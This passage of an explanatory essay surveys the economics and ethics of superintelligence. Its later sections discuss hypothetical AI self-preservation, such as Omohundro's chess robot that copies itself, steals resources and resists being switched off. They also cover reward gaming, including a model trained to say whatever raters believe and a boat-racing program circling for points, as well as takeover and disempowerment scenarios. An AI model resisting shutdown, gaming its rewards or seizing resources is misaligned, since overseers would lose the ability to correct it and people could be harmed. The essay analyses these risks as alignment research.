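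Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that Jones and Tonetti expect automation too late. In their fastest scenario, the economy grows by 13% a year in 2040, while Bayesian Investor predicts at least 30%. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between economists and AI executives to their disagreement about bottlenecks. Both sides accept that growth could explode once machines can do everything, but they disagree about how long the last tasks will take to automate, which can't be determined from Jones and Tonetti's model.

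Bottlenecks might make AI more dangerous. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that if an economy depends on every link in a chain, it suffers badly when someone breaks one, for example by using AI to hack the financial system.

### What the figures show so far

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by at most 0.66% over ten years. He thought the gain would be below 0.53%, because many tasks depend heavily on context and have no clear measure of success for a machine to learn from. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and estimated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times his upper estimate.

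The evidence since then can't settle this. Acemoglu's estimate comes to about 0.07 percentage points a year, and productivity growth varies by far more than that from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI. The estimate also covers a decade in which people still do the hard tasks, so even if it proves right, it can't be used to predict what a superintelligence could do.

Employment figures show no collapse either. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, told Patel that the share of prime-age people with jobs in 2026 was the highest ever apart from the peak in 2000. Workers in particular jobs could still be doing badly. Imas gave the example of American telephone operators, whose work companies automated between 1920 and 1940. Most of them found other jobs, but at lower pay. He also complained that economists lack good data on which jobs are appearing and disappearing.

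### What abundance cannot supply

Some things stay scarce however much people produce, because their value depends on other people not having them. The economist Fred Hirsch called these positional goods. Examples include a place at the most prestigious university and the best table in a restaurant. If a hundred houses overlook a famous bay and everyone's income rises tenfold, the houses cost ten times as much and the same hundred families live in them. A superintelligence might build new bays, or virtual ones indistinguishable from the original, but it couldn't put everyone in the top tenth of a ranking.

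Human attention has a similar limit. Everyone has 24 hours a day, and on average people can't receive more attention from each other than they give. An AI system could listen to everyone at once, and some people might find that just as good. Others would still want a human audience, and not all of them could have a large one.

Imas described an experiment in which he and his colleagues asked people to bid real money for an art print. When there was only one copy, people offered much more for it if a human had made it than if AI had. When there were 500 copies, the price of the human-made print fell a lot, while the price of the AI-made print stayed about the same. Imas thinks people were paying for a connection with the artist, which is weaker when 499 others own the same print. He expects many services to keep a role for people for similar reasons. For example, a machine might do the paperwork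 and the diagnosis, while a doctor breaks the news.

This could keep people in work even if machines could do everything. Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch who took part in the same interview, is doubtful. He imagined a Mongolian economist centuries ago trying to predict what people would buy once machines made everything cheap. That economist might have expected people to buy all the yogurt, yurts and horses they wanted and spend the rest of their money on singers. In fact, people invented so many new goods that they still spend very little on singers. Trammell expects this to continue, though he admits it could go either way.

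Positional goods make it impossible to end all scarcity, but they are a much smaller obstacle to the other promises. People don't need a famous view to escape poverty, and they can invent new ways to be admired, such as new sports with their own champions. Scarce land is a more serious problem because people need land for food and housing as well as for status. If solar farms and robot factories push up its price, people on a fixed income might be worse off even as the world gets much richer.

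### Who owns the machines

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to become ever more concentrated, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) argues that he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. Until now, as owners have accumulated machines, each extra machine has been less useful because there were too few people to run it, and each worker has become more valuable. Wages have risen along with wealth, so workers still receive about 60% of all income. If machines could do all the work, they would stay useful however many there were, and almost all income would go to their owners.

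Ownership is already very unequal. The Gini coefficient is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in public companies. About 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022. Poor countries would suffer too. They have grown quickly by importing machines that make their cheap labour more productive, and cheap labour would no longer be an advantage.

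Trammell and Patel conclude that only a progressive global tax on capital could stop inequality from becoming extreme, and they explain why such a tax would be hard to maintain. Investors can already move their money to countries with lower taxes, and robot factories could go almost anywhere, since they wouldn't need local workers. Governments could tax land and other natural resources without driving them abroad, but these bring in only about 5% of the world's income, so taxing them wouldn't raise enough to keep wealth equal.

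Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses a less extreme prediction, in which everyone gets equally good investment advice from AI and every fortune grows at the same rate. The gaps between people would stay the same instead of widening, but nobody could work their way up.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, argues that workers' share of income would fall to zero only under very special conditions. Machines would have to be perfect substitutes for people at every task, or the return on capital would have to stay high enough to reward saving forever, however many machines there were. Rapid progress makes the second condition harder to meet because machines become obsolete sooner and owners have to spend more on replacing them. The owners' share might rise to 70% and then stop. While it was rising, a tax on capital would reduce the number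 of machines and therefore lower wages.

Albrecht is right that the tax could hurt workers if governments introduced it too early. His doubts about the end point are less convincing for superintelligence, because a machine that surpasses people at nearly every task comes close to meeting his first condition. That condition hasn't been met yet. Trammell told Patel that even in computers and electronics, workers still receive about half of the income across the whole supply chain.

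Workers can earn more even if their share of total income falls. Suppose their share drops from 60% to 30%. If output grows tenfold, workers as a group earn five times as much as before. If output only doubles, they earn the same, and if it grows by half, they lose a quarter. The worst case for workers is therefore AI that is good enough to replace them but not to make the economy much richer.

Even if no one earned wages, ending poverty would cost the machines' owners very little. If world output rose tenfold and the population stayed the same, a 5% tax shared equally would give every person on Earth more than $6,000 a year. The owners would have to agree to pay it, or governments would have to be strong enough to make them. Whether either happens depends on who controls the machines. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi points out that Trammell and Patel's argument makes a more basic assumption,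 that the world will still support human beings after full automation.

### Living without need

Abundance might also leave people with nothing worth doing. Growth models can't address this worry because, as *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) observes, a goal of only consumption or survival leaves out much of what makes a life good.

In his 1930 essay "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren", John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a hundred years people in advanced countries would be four to eight times richer and would work about fifteen hours a week. Growth of 2% a year makes people about seven times richer in a century, so he did well on income, but he was badly wrong about hours. Part of the reason may be that, as Keynes noted, people have some needs only because they want to feel superior to others, and these might never run out. He looked forward to a life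 of leisure but dreaded the adjustment, because people had struggled to make a living for so long that he thought many might break down when they no longer had to.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom extends the worry beyond paid work. Retired people can cope without a job because plenty of other things still need doing. In the world Bostrom imagines, machines could do those things better too. A gardener would know that a robot could grow better roses, and a parent might suspect that a machine would be better at raising the children. Even exercise would be unnecessary for health if a pill worked just as well.

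One reply is that many activities only count if you do them yourself. Marathon runners could cover the distance faster by taxi, but they want to run it. Chess players still compete for prizes and draw crowds decades after computers surpassed them. People also have obligations that nobody else can meet for them. If you promised to come to a friend's wedding, sending a robot wouldn't keep the promise. Bostrom relies on purposes like these, along with pleasure and rich experience, to argue that life in such a world could still be very good.

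This reply is incomplete because a game can't replace work that matters to other people. A doctor who saves a patient has done something that mattered whether or not she enjoyed it, but nobody is worse off if she stops playing a game. In *Singularity Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky suggests that a mind able to redesign itself could choose not to be bored by the predictable details of its own workings. That might cure boredom, but people could still wonder whether anything they do makes a difference.

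People like the doctor would suffer a real loss, but it would come from their patients no longer being ill, and the patients would hardly want to be ill again for a doctor's sake. The same is true of poverty. Someone who walks two hours a day to fetch water for her family has a clear purpose, but she would still be better off with a tap.

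## What it would mean for a higher intelligence to serve human interests

Cures and abundance would benefit people only if a superintelligence served human interests, and "serving people" has several meanings that can require opposite actions. Anyone who builds a superintelligence has to choose one of these meanings or some mixture of them.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020), a philosopher at DeepMind, divides the problem into a technical part, how to make a machine act reliably on a chosen aim, and a normative part, which aim to choose. He doubts that the two parts separate neatly enough for engineers to solve the technical part now and let philosophers supply the values later. Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise its total reward, which closely resembles utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness.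 It is less clear how to train such a system to respect a right, which forbids certain acts however much good they would do. The choice of training method may therefore settle part of the normative question in advance.

### Six targets

Gabriel distinguishes six aims that designers could give a machine:

1. Instructions: it does what I tell it to do.
2. Intentions: it does what I meant by my instructions.
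3. Revealed preferences: it does what my behaviour suggests I prefer.
4. Informed preferences: it does what I would want if I had the facts and reasoned well.
5. Interests: it does what is good for me, whether or not I want it.
6. Values: it does what morality requires, by the standards of some person or society.

Following instructions literally is dangerous because people rarely say everything they mean. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and got exactly that. Gabriel gives the modern example of a program that researchers trained to maximise its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The program went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

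People's behaviour doesn't clearly show what they want, because the same action can serve many different aims. Someone who walks to work may enjoy the exercise, dislike the bus or be short of money. People also want things that harm them, and some want to harm others. Those who have had few opportunities may have learned to want very little, so a machine that satisfied their preferences would leave them deprived. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) concludes that preferences are useful evidence of people's values but should not themselves be the target of alignment.

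"Values" is a vague word, though. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that Gabriel's definition is hard to put into practice, and proposes defining values as the criteria people use to make choices, excluding those that are only a means to something else. A patient choosing a doctor might care about honesty for its own sake, but about a short waiting list only because she wants treatment soon. Researchers can ask people about these criteria. But an employer who picks staff by race is also using a criterion, so a designer who has recorded people's values under this definition must still decide which ones to respect.

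### A request to end disease

If someone with authority over a superintelligence asked it to end disease, it could look for cures, but it could also control what people eat, whom they meet and which risks they take.

If a machine that only follows instructions were told to end human disease, it would have no reason to prefer cures to restrictions on people. Restrictions would start working sooner, and it could impose them while also developing cures. It could even sterilise everyone, since human disease would end when the last person died.

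A machine that followed the speaker's intentions would reject that plan, because the speaker obviously meant healthy people leading ordinary lives. But the speaker may never have formed any intention about smokers, and a machine that acts very fast can't stop to ask about every such case. If the speaker is a health minister who does intend to ban cigarettes and sugar, the machine would help ban them.

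Following revealed preferences would lead to nearly the opposite result. People buy cigarettes and skip check-ups, so the machine would leave them alone, or even make cigarettes easier to get. It would treat an addict's purchase like anyone else's. A villager who never sees a doctor because the nearest one is a day's walk away might appear not to want medical care.

A machine that served people's informed preferences would help a smoker quit if she would do so once she fully understood the danger, but it would leave cigarettes to a smoker who knows the odds and enjoys smoking anyway. Informed preferences can still endanger others, as when a man with infectious tuberculosis understands the risk to other passengers and still prefers to take the bus.

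A machine that promoted people's interests might take the cigarettes from both smokers. Gabriel counts both autonomy and health as parts of well-being, so the machine would have to weigh the smokers' loss of autonomy against the benefit to their health, but they couldn't overrule its decision. If it added up everyone's interests, it might also force a few hundred people into dangerous drug trials to save millions.

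Rights would rule out the forced trials. Gabriel mentions John Stuart Mill's harm principle, under which people may act as they wish unless they harm someone else. A machine that followed it could keep the man with tuberculosis off the bus but couldn't take away anyone's cigarettes. Some disease would probably remain, and the machine would have left the request partly unfulfilled on purpose.

Greater ability would remove some of these conflicts. If a pill cured lung cancer, there would be much less reason to ban smoking. But some people would refuse the pill, and some parents would refuse it for their children. Developing the pill would also take time, and restrictions on smoking could save lives until it was ready.

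### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a more elaborate version of informed preferences. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would respect his decision but not what Yudkowsky calls his volition, which is what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

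Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligence to work out the volition of every living person and act where those volitions agreed. He describes volition as what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they want to be, and had spent more time growing up together. The third condition covers cases such as Fred wanting to murder Steve out of hatred. The murder isn't part of Fred's volition if he believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill and would be horrified by his earlier self once the hatred faded.

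The machine would track three difficulties. "Spread" is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wish is, "muddle" is how much it contradicts itself, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now. Agreement would depend on strength as well as numbers, so a clear, strong wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference held by 60%. Yudkowsky also suggested that the machine should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Before finishing the essay, he had second thoughts about these rules because they might make the original design too hard to replace. If humanity's wishes proved too chaotic to predict, the machine would call a programmer or shut down.

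This target would probably favour curing disease, since nearly everyone wants to be well and would presumably go on wanting it. It would be less likely to favour a smoking ban, because committed smokers could block it. Yudkowsky had the danger of protecting people against their will in mind, and mentions "With Folded Hands", a science fiction story in which robots protect people from pain and leave them no liberty.

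Eliezer Yudkowsky didn't want programmers to write their own moral principles into the machine permanently, because they might be wrong or leave something out. Instead, the machine's first task would be to find out what humanity would want to replace it with. To test this approach, he asked what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and honestly wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. He wouldn't advise them to rely on their present beliefs, so he thought he shouldn't rely on his own. This is a good argument for humility, but it only persuades people who already suspect they might be wrong.

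Yudkowsky admits the result could still be ugly. If 80% of extrapolated humanity were selfish, that majority might vote to exclude the other 20%. He refuses to add a bill of rights, because the programmers would then rule the world through it. He allows at most a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could switch the machine off but not steer it. Even a good outcome might horrify the judge, much as the America of 2000 would have horrified many Americans in 1800.

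It is also unclear why Fred's extrapolated self should have authority over Fred. Yudkowsky himself says nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He thinks machines require different precautions from people, partly because people are bad at predicting what others would want. But even if a machine correctly predicted that Fred would give up his religion after fifty years of study, Fred could still reasonably object to its closing his church today.

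Gabriel thinks designers need a fair way of choosing principles that people with very different beliefs could endorse after reflection. He doesn't think they need to find the true moral theory. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) adds that people have to settle on these principles collectively, or some will impose their views on others. The process would be slow and might fail, but people could take part in it, whereas Yudkowsky's machine would work out their agreement for them.

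### Whose interests count

Most of these targets refer to "me" or to "society". Alignment research has often assumed a single user, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether developers should also consider everyone else a system affects.

The case for including everyone alive is that everyone would share the risk. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) gives the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If someone builds a superintelligence that could kill everyone, she bears part of the risk without having agreed to it, so fairness requires that she also receive a share of the benefits. She would receive none from a machine that served only its developer or the developer's country.

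Future people can't express preferences, so a machine that followed preferences would protect them only as far as living people care about them. Gabriel expects living people to care less about those in the distant future, and thinks it better to recognise that future people matter in themselves. Yudkowsky's machine would begin with the people alive today and let them decide whether to include others, such as chimpanzees, so anyone left out at the start would depend on their generosity.

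Even a little generosity might be enough to protect animals. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a planner who cares slightly about animals but allows factory farming because meat would otherwise cost too much. If society became rich enough, that slight concern would lead the planner to end the practice. They call this "epsilon-magnanimity", after the symbol mathematicians use for a very small quantity, and argue that in a very rich world the main thing is for concern for others to be greater than zero. This works for interests that take few resources to satisfy and that nobody actively opposes. It doesn't help if powerful people want to dominate others, because a larger economy doesn't make that wish compatible with other people's wish not to be dominated.

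The machine might have interests of its own. Developers create large numbers of AI agents during training, and nobody knows how sophisticated an agent has to be before it can suffer. An agent's suffering could go unnoticed, since it might have no face or voice. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be possible to design an intelligent machine with no interest in being free, in which case making it serve people might not wrong it.

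Voting rights would be a problem even if everyone agreed that some machines were persons. A digital citizen could copy itself a million times before an election, and every copy might vote the same way. A democracy would have to deny some persons an equal vote, restrict copying, or let whoever could afford the most copies win.

### A machine loyal to a few

A machine that does exactly what its owner intends may be a technical success and still be a disaster for everyone else. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse to obey. Bostrom and colleagues point out that automated security and surveillance could keep a regime in power without support from the public or even a wider elite. A superintelligence could also do the rest of these people's work. If it were perfectly loyal to a dictator, nobody's refusal could stop him. A kinder owner would use it better, but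 everyone would still depend on his goodwill and that of his successors.

In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse call this "human takeover". They include it among the "grand challenges" an intelligence explosion would bring, and argue against the common view that everything depends on whether AI is aligned. The other challenges include takeover by AI itself, new weapons, lock-in of one set of values, the rights of digital minds, claims to resources in space, and damage to people's ability to work out what is true.

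Speed would make all of these harder. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort is growing about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows about 4%. They expect that once AI matches human researchers, it could produce a century of technological progress in a decade. They imagine the years from 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. In that timeline, the United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that he and the others involved would probably have chosen a much riskier course if they had had only 24 hours to decide.

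They recommend spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, keeping advanced AI available to many parties, and holding the people who control it accountable. Wider access would make it harder for one group to seize power, but it would also give more people the means to build dangerous weapons. Several democratic governments could share control of the most dangerous systems without opening them to everyone, though they would have to trust one another to comply.

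### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose control without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well because they need people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and consumers can spend mainly because employers need their work. States need taxpayers and soldiers, so they have had a reason to provide schools and extend political rights. Even harmful ideologies have needed living followers, so the ones that destroyed their communities tended to disappear too.

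If AI systems did the work, companies and states would need people less. This could weaken people's influence without any AI system plotting against them. A company that insisted on people checking every decision would lose business to one that didn't. A state that relied on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Those companies could then use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, making it harder for voters to protect human jobs.

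Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people might be richer than now but have less and less say over how society develops. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose cultures are in some ways livelier than ever but have little influence within the states around them. In the absolute case, AI operations would outbid people for land and energy until people struggled to afford necessities.

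Oil-rich states offer a partial test of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Governments funded by oil revenue instead of taxes have often been less democratic, which fits the argument. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and has remained one. Strong institutions can apparently resist the incentive, at least while the state still needs its people for other things.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. A serious accident or a public revolt might interrupt it and give people a chance to regain influence.

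Even if every person had a superintelligent adviser that served her interests and warned her about what was happening, the warning wouldn't be enough. An honest adviser might tell a factory owner that she will go bankrupt unless she replaces her workers, and the same advice would be correct for all her competitors. The advisers would have to help people make agreements and enforce them while people still had enough power to do so. Kulveit and colleagues think that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for this, and that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions won't be enough.

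### What policy would have to secure

Bostrom and colleagues try to describe good policy without choosing a moral theory, by asking how the prospect of superintelligence should change the priorities people already have. For example, however much someone values equality today, there may be reasons to give it more weight when one invention could make its owner vastly richer than everyone else. They arrive at twelve aims in four groups.

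| Group | What policy should secure |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | Progress towards safe superintelligence, with benefits arriving soon; good safety techniques and a cautious approach; drastic stabilising measures if catastrophe would otherwise follow; limited chaos and conflict |
| Allocation | A share of the benefits for everyone exposed to the risk; a little spending on many widely acceptable causes; enough continuity to avoid needless upheaval in wealth and power |
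| Population | Protection of sentient digital minds; coordinated decisions about creating new beings |
| Process | Wise decision-makers who understand the technology; the ability to decide quickly or to slow development down; laws and norms that can adapt |

Most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling nobody's. So ordinary people, like the rivals in an AI race, have a practical reason to want power shared before anyone knows who will win.

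Some of the twelve aims conflict. Preventing a catastrophe might require intensive global surveillance or a single world authority, which a dictator would also want. Quick decisions leave less time to consult the public. Bostrom and colleagues don't offer a general ranking of the aims, so the list is more useful for finding what a proposal has neglected than for choosing between proposals.

### Servant, guardian or partner

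A servant carries out people's instructions or intentions and leaves the decisions to them, even when they decide badly. In the disease example, the health minister would decide whether to ban cigarettes. The public would govern itself only if it could control the minister.

A guardian protects people's interests even against their wishes. It could make them healthy and safe, but if it took away their cigarettes, they would have no way to remove the guardian. Bostrom and colleagues suggest a more limited guardian. If a machine became so persuasive that it could talk almost anyone into almost any deal, consent would offer little protection, so an "AI guardian" might have to approve important deals on a person's behalf, much as the law gives children extra protection. This would restrict some of the person's choices in order to protect them from manipulation.

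They also ask whether voting would keep its value if a superintelligence could work out what people want without asking them. Taking part in politics might even come to seem perverse if it only made things worse. But voters can also remove a government they have misjudged, which they couldn't do to a machine that merely predicted their preferences, perhaps wrongly.

Yudkowsky says that his proposal never hands humanity's destiny to an outside god, and that people's direct votes would count for more as they grew wiser. At first, though, the machine would be very close to a guardian. Its prediction of what people would want could overrule what they actually decided, and Yudkowsky guesses that it should not argue with them or show them its reasoning, because they ought to develop their own philosophies.

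A partner would argue with people, and could refuse to help with some things, but would not overrule them. It might develop cures, refuse to run forced trials, explain the harms of smoking and leave decisions about cigarettes to the public. People would keep more self-government than under a guardian, and would have some protection against a bad ruler, which a servant would not provide. But the arrangement is fragile, because a far more intelligent partner could probably stop cooperating whenever it liked.

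AI companies now publish their own mixtures of these roles. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI describes something close to a servant with limits. A model should put OpenAI's rules first, then the instructions of developers who build products on its models, then those of users. It should follow the spirit of an instruction as well as its wording, and it should not pursue goals of its own, such as preserving itself or enforcing morality.

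Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes a relationship closer to a partnership. Anthropic wants Claude to have good values of its own and to refuse seriously unethical requests, even from Anthropic, but for now it asks Claude to give higher priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight of AI. Anthropic also absolutely forbids Claude to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power, and it treats Claude's moral status as an open question.

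These documents state what the companies want, which may differ from how their models behave. Anthropic says it has more authority over Claude than users do because current laws and norms make it responsible for Claude's training and oversight. It doesn't claim to be wiser. This justification is reasonable for a product but would be much less satisfactory for a superintelligence, because most of the people it would affect have no vote on those laws.

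## Whether it would serve them by default

Many people hope that any sufficiently intelligent machine would work out the right aim for itself. If it did, choosing what a superintelligence should aim at would matter much less. More intelligent people can see further ahead and understand others better, so it seems natural to expect a mind far more intelligent than ours to be kinder too.

### An early believer

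Eliezer Yudkowsky, who now argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, at first believed that it would be moral. In *Sites*, a message announcing two of his web pages, Yudkowsky (1996) gave the "Interim Meaning of Life" as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" He recalls in *My Childhood Death Spiral* that when someone asked how he knew a superintelligence would be moral, he thought the answer was obvious. He had used his intelligence to work out his own ethics, and nobody could teach a chimpanzee the Prisoner's Dilemma, a puzzle about when to cooperate, so he concluded that superintelligence implied "supermorality".

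By 1997 he had a more formal argument, which he reconstructs in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. If life has no meaning, every outcome is worth the same, so that possibility can be ignored when making a decision. If there is a 1% chance that life has a meaning, and in that case building a superintelligence is worth 100 points more than not building one, the expected gain from building it is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 0 = 1 point. The gain stays positive however small the chance is. He thought humans needed a superintelligence to discover the meaning of life because they had failed to do it themselves. Anyone who objected that the machine would wipe out humanity had to believe either that this was the right thing to do or that nothing was, and if nothing was, the objection gave no reason against building it.

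Yudkowsky later saw that he had assumed a truth about what is right would compel any mind that discovered it. A machine could know that people call murder wrong and still have no reason to avoid it. The calculation also assigns zero value to every outcome in a meaningless world, although people in that world would still prefer to live. According to *That Tiny Note of Discord*, this second problem occurred to him in 2000, when he thought of Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute and would probably rather not die even if life were meaningless. So he began working out how to give a machine a fallback morality.

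He finally changed his mind because of a science fiction story he was trying to write, about a physical effect that forced certain outcomes to happen. He noticed that this effect, natural selection and human intelligence all push the future into a narrow range of possibilities. *My Naturalistic Awakening* calls anything that does this an optimisation process. The definition doesn't specify which outcomes the process favours, so a powerful one could steer the future anywhere. He looked again at his 1997 design and concluded that it would have wiped out humanity for no purpose, leaving behind computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* recounts that in late 2002 he accepted that he had to stop and admit he didn't yet know how to build such a machine.

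He deserves credit for giving up a view on which he had staked his career. But he gave it up because of an argument, so his change of mind supports the new view only as much as that argument does.

### Hume and Kant

Chalmers connects the question to an old dispute in philosophy. Immanuel Kant held that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. David Hume held that reason doesn't determine what anyone values, so a being could value anything, however rational it was. If Kant was right, and if greater intelligence brings greater rationality, an intelligence explosion would also bring a "morality explosion".

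Both conditions are doubtful. Kant may have meant a special sort of rationality that already includes morality, and a machine could be excellent at physics and planning without it. Chalmers leans towards Hume but says he can't be certain. Even if Kant is right, a machine that reasoned its way to better values might reject ours as irrational.

Arguments led people to stop accepting slavery, but those arguments relied on the sympathy readers already felt for some people. Opponents of slavery showed these readers that they had no good reason to withhold it from others. A machine that started with no sympathy for anyone would have none to extend, so this example of moral progress supports Kant less than it seems to.

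### Any aim at any level of intelligence

If intelligence doesn't bring goodness, the case for expecting danger has three premises:

1. A machine can combine great intelligence with almost any aim.
2. Almost any aim gives a capable machine reason to gather resources and to keep people from stopping it.
3. Training does not reliably give a machine the aim its designers intended.

A superintelligence could therefore destroy humanity without having anything against people.

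Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls the first premise the orthogonality thesis. He claims that, with a few exceptions, any level of intelligence can be combined with any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding the means to an end, and a machine could use all of that skill to count the grains of sand on a beach. The exceptions include very simple minds, which couldn't hold a complicated goal, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

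He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man with no interest in what happens to him on future Tuesdays. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still be very good at planning around it. Similarly, even if moral facts exist and would motivate anyone who fully understood them, a machine might be an excellent planner and lack the ability to understand them.

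These arguments make the thesis hard to deny, but it is little guide to which machines people will build. A book could contain almost any string of letters, yet nearly all the books in a library make sense because people choose what to write. Bostrom accepted that designers might build a superintelligence that values human welfare, and that one copied from a human brain might inherit human motives, but he thought a machine that cared only about the digits of pi would probably be easier to make. That was plausible in 2012, when many people expected programmers to write a machine's goal in code. It is much less obvious for systems that learn from human writing, because nobody knows how to give them a goal as simple as calculating pi.

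### What a chess robot would need

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro supplied the second premise. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he lists tendencies that he expects in any sufficiently advanced AI unless its designers explicitly counteract them. His 2008 conference talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot would copy itself onto other machines, steal resources and resist anyone who tried to switch it off.

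The robot doesn't need to fear death to behave like this. Suppose it expects to win 1,000 games a year for the next ten years, and there is a 1% chance that its owner will unplug it for good today. That risk lowers its expected total by 100 wins, so it would give up 50 wins to avoid being unplugged. The same calculation applies to a robot that makes paperclips. Bostrom, who calls this pattern instrumental convergence, dislikes the word "drive" for it. He points out that most people fill in their tax returns because not doing so would interfere with nearly anything else they want, but nobody has a drive to do it.

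Yudkowsky expects a self-modifying mind to keep its original motives because it would have reason to protect its goals. He and his colleagues compare it to Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people. This tendency is reassuring if a machine's aims are good, but it would also make a machine with bad aims resist correction.

A limited aim gives a machine much less reason to do any of this. A robot that has to win one game this afternoon and then stop gains little by escaping. Bostrom replies that even a machine asked for exactly 32 paperclips might go on acquiring resources to check its count, but his example depends on the machine losing nothing by using those resources. Suppose the machine starts with a 1% doubt about its count, and each check removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt. The first check is then worth 0.9% of the value of the task and the second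 0.09%. If the designers set a penalty of 0.5% of that value for each check, the machine will check once and stop. It is hard, though, to set a suitable penalty for every side effect that people care about. Customers may also want machines with more ambitious aims, such as running a company at a profit for years.

Omohundro also uses an economic theorem to predict that advanced machines will maximise a single measure of value. An agent with inconsistent preferences can give things up and get nothing in return. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis would waste money travelling in circles. Omohundro expects that a machine able to rewrite itself will remove such weaknesses. Bostrom is less sure, since an agent that never meets anyone ready to exploit its inconsistency may lose little by it.

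The comments on *My Naturalistic Awakening* contain a more serious objection. A reader called Roko described a program that switches between two states forever, and said that it doesn't maximise anything. Another reader answered that it maximises alternation. Roko replied that if whole histories can have value, every agent trivially maximises something. This is right, so the theorem alone can't show that a machine will seek power. Even a machine that always shuts down when asked maximises something. The second premise holds only for machines whose goals concern results in the world well into the future, and whether people will build such machines depends on how people train them.

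### What training rewards

Engineers train a modern AI model by rewarding some of its behaviour, and an algorithm adjusts billions of numbers inside the model to make that behaviour more likely. The engineers don't write the model's aims directly, and many different aims can produce the same rewarded behaviour.

Suppose people rate a model's answers and get 5% of the ratings wrong, approving false answers and rejecting true ones. A model that always told the truth would win approval 95% of the time, while one that always said whatever the raters would believe could win it every time. Training for approval therefore slightly favours the second model, although everyone involved wanted the first. The boat-racing program that went round in circles collecting points had a similar fault, but it was obvious to anyone watching.

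In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky discusses an early form of this disagreement. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, had proposed training machines to recognise human happiness in faces, voices and body language, and to value it. Yudkowsky feared that such a machine would fill the world with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard answered that a machine better than humans at recognising expressions certainly wouldn't mistake such pictures for happy people.

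Hibbard was right about recognition, since present models can easily tell a happy person from a drawing of a smile. But a machine that can tell them apart might still make the drawings if training had led it to pursue whatever produced the reward. Similarly, Omohundro's chess robot might have an accurate concept of winning, but if its aim is to increase the number in the register that counts its wins, it can do that without playing.

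### Indifference

Yudkowsky and colleagues think a machine may have other uses for scarce resources that people need, such as energy. They consider this a more plausible danger than robots rebelling out of resentment, as they do in films. A machine could harm people without hating them, just as farmers have cleared forests without hating the birds that lived there.

The machine's aims wouldn't have to be absurd to endanger us. Chalmers gives the example of a system that values scientific progress but is neutral about human existence, and says we couldn't expect to survive it in the long run.

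One objection is that a superintelligence could spare people by giving up almost none of its resources. The Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so if a machine could use all the rest, even a very slight concern for people might be enough to save them, as Bostrom and colleagues argue about generosity in a world with vast resources. This is a good reason to think that alignment doesn't have to be perfect. But a machine with no concern for people at all would still take the last billionth. And before it could reach the rest of the Sun's energy, it would depend on land and power stations that people also need, and people might still be able to switch it off or build a rival. The machine could be most dangerous at that stage, when it could already defeat people but sparing them would still take more than a tiny share of its resources.

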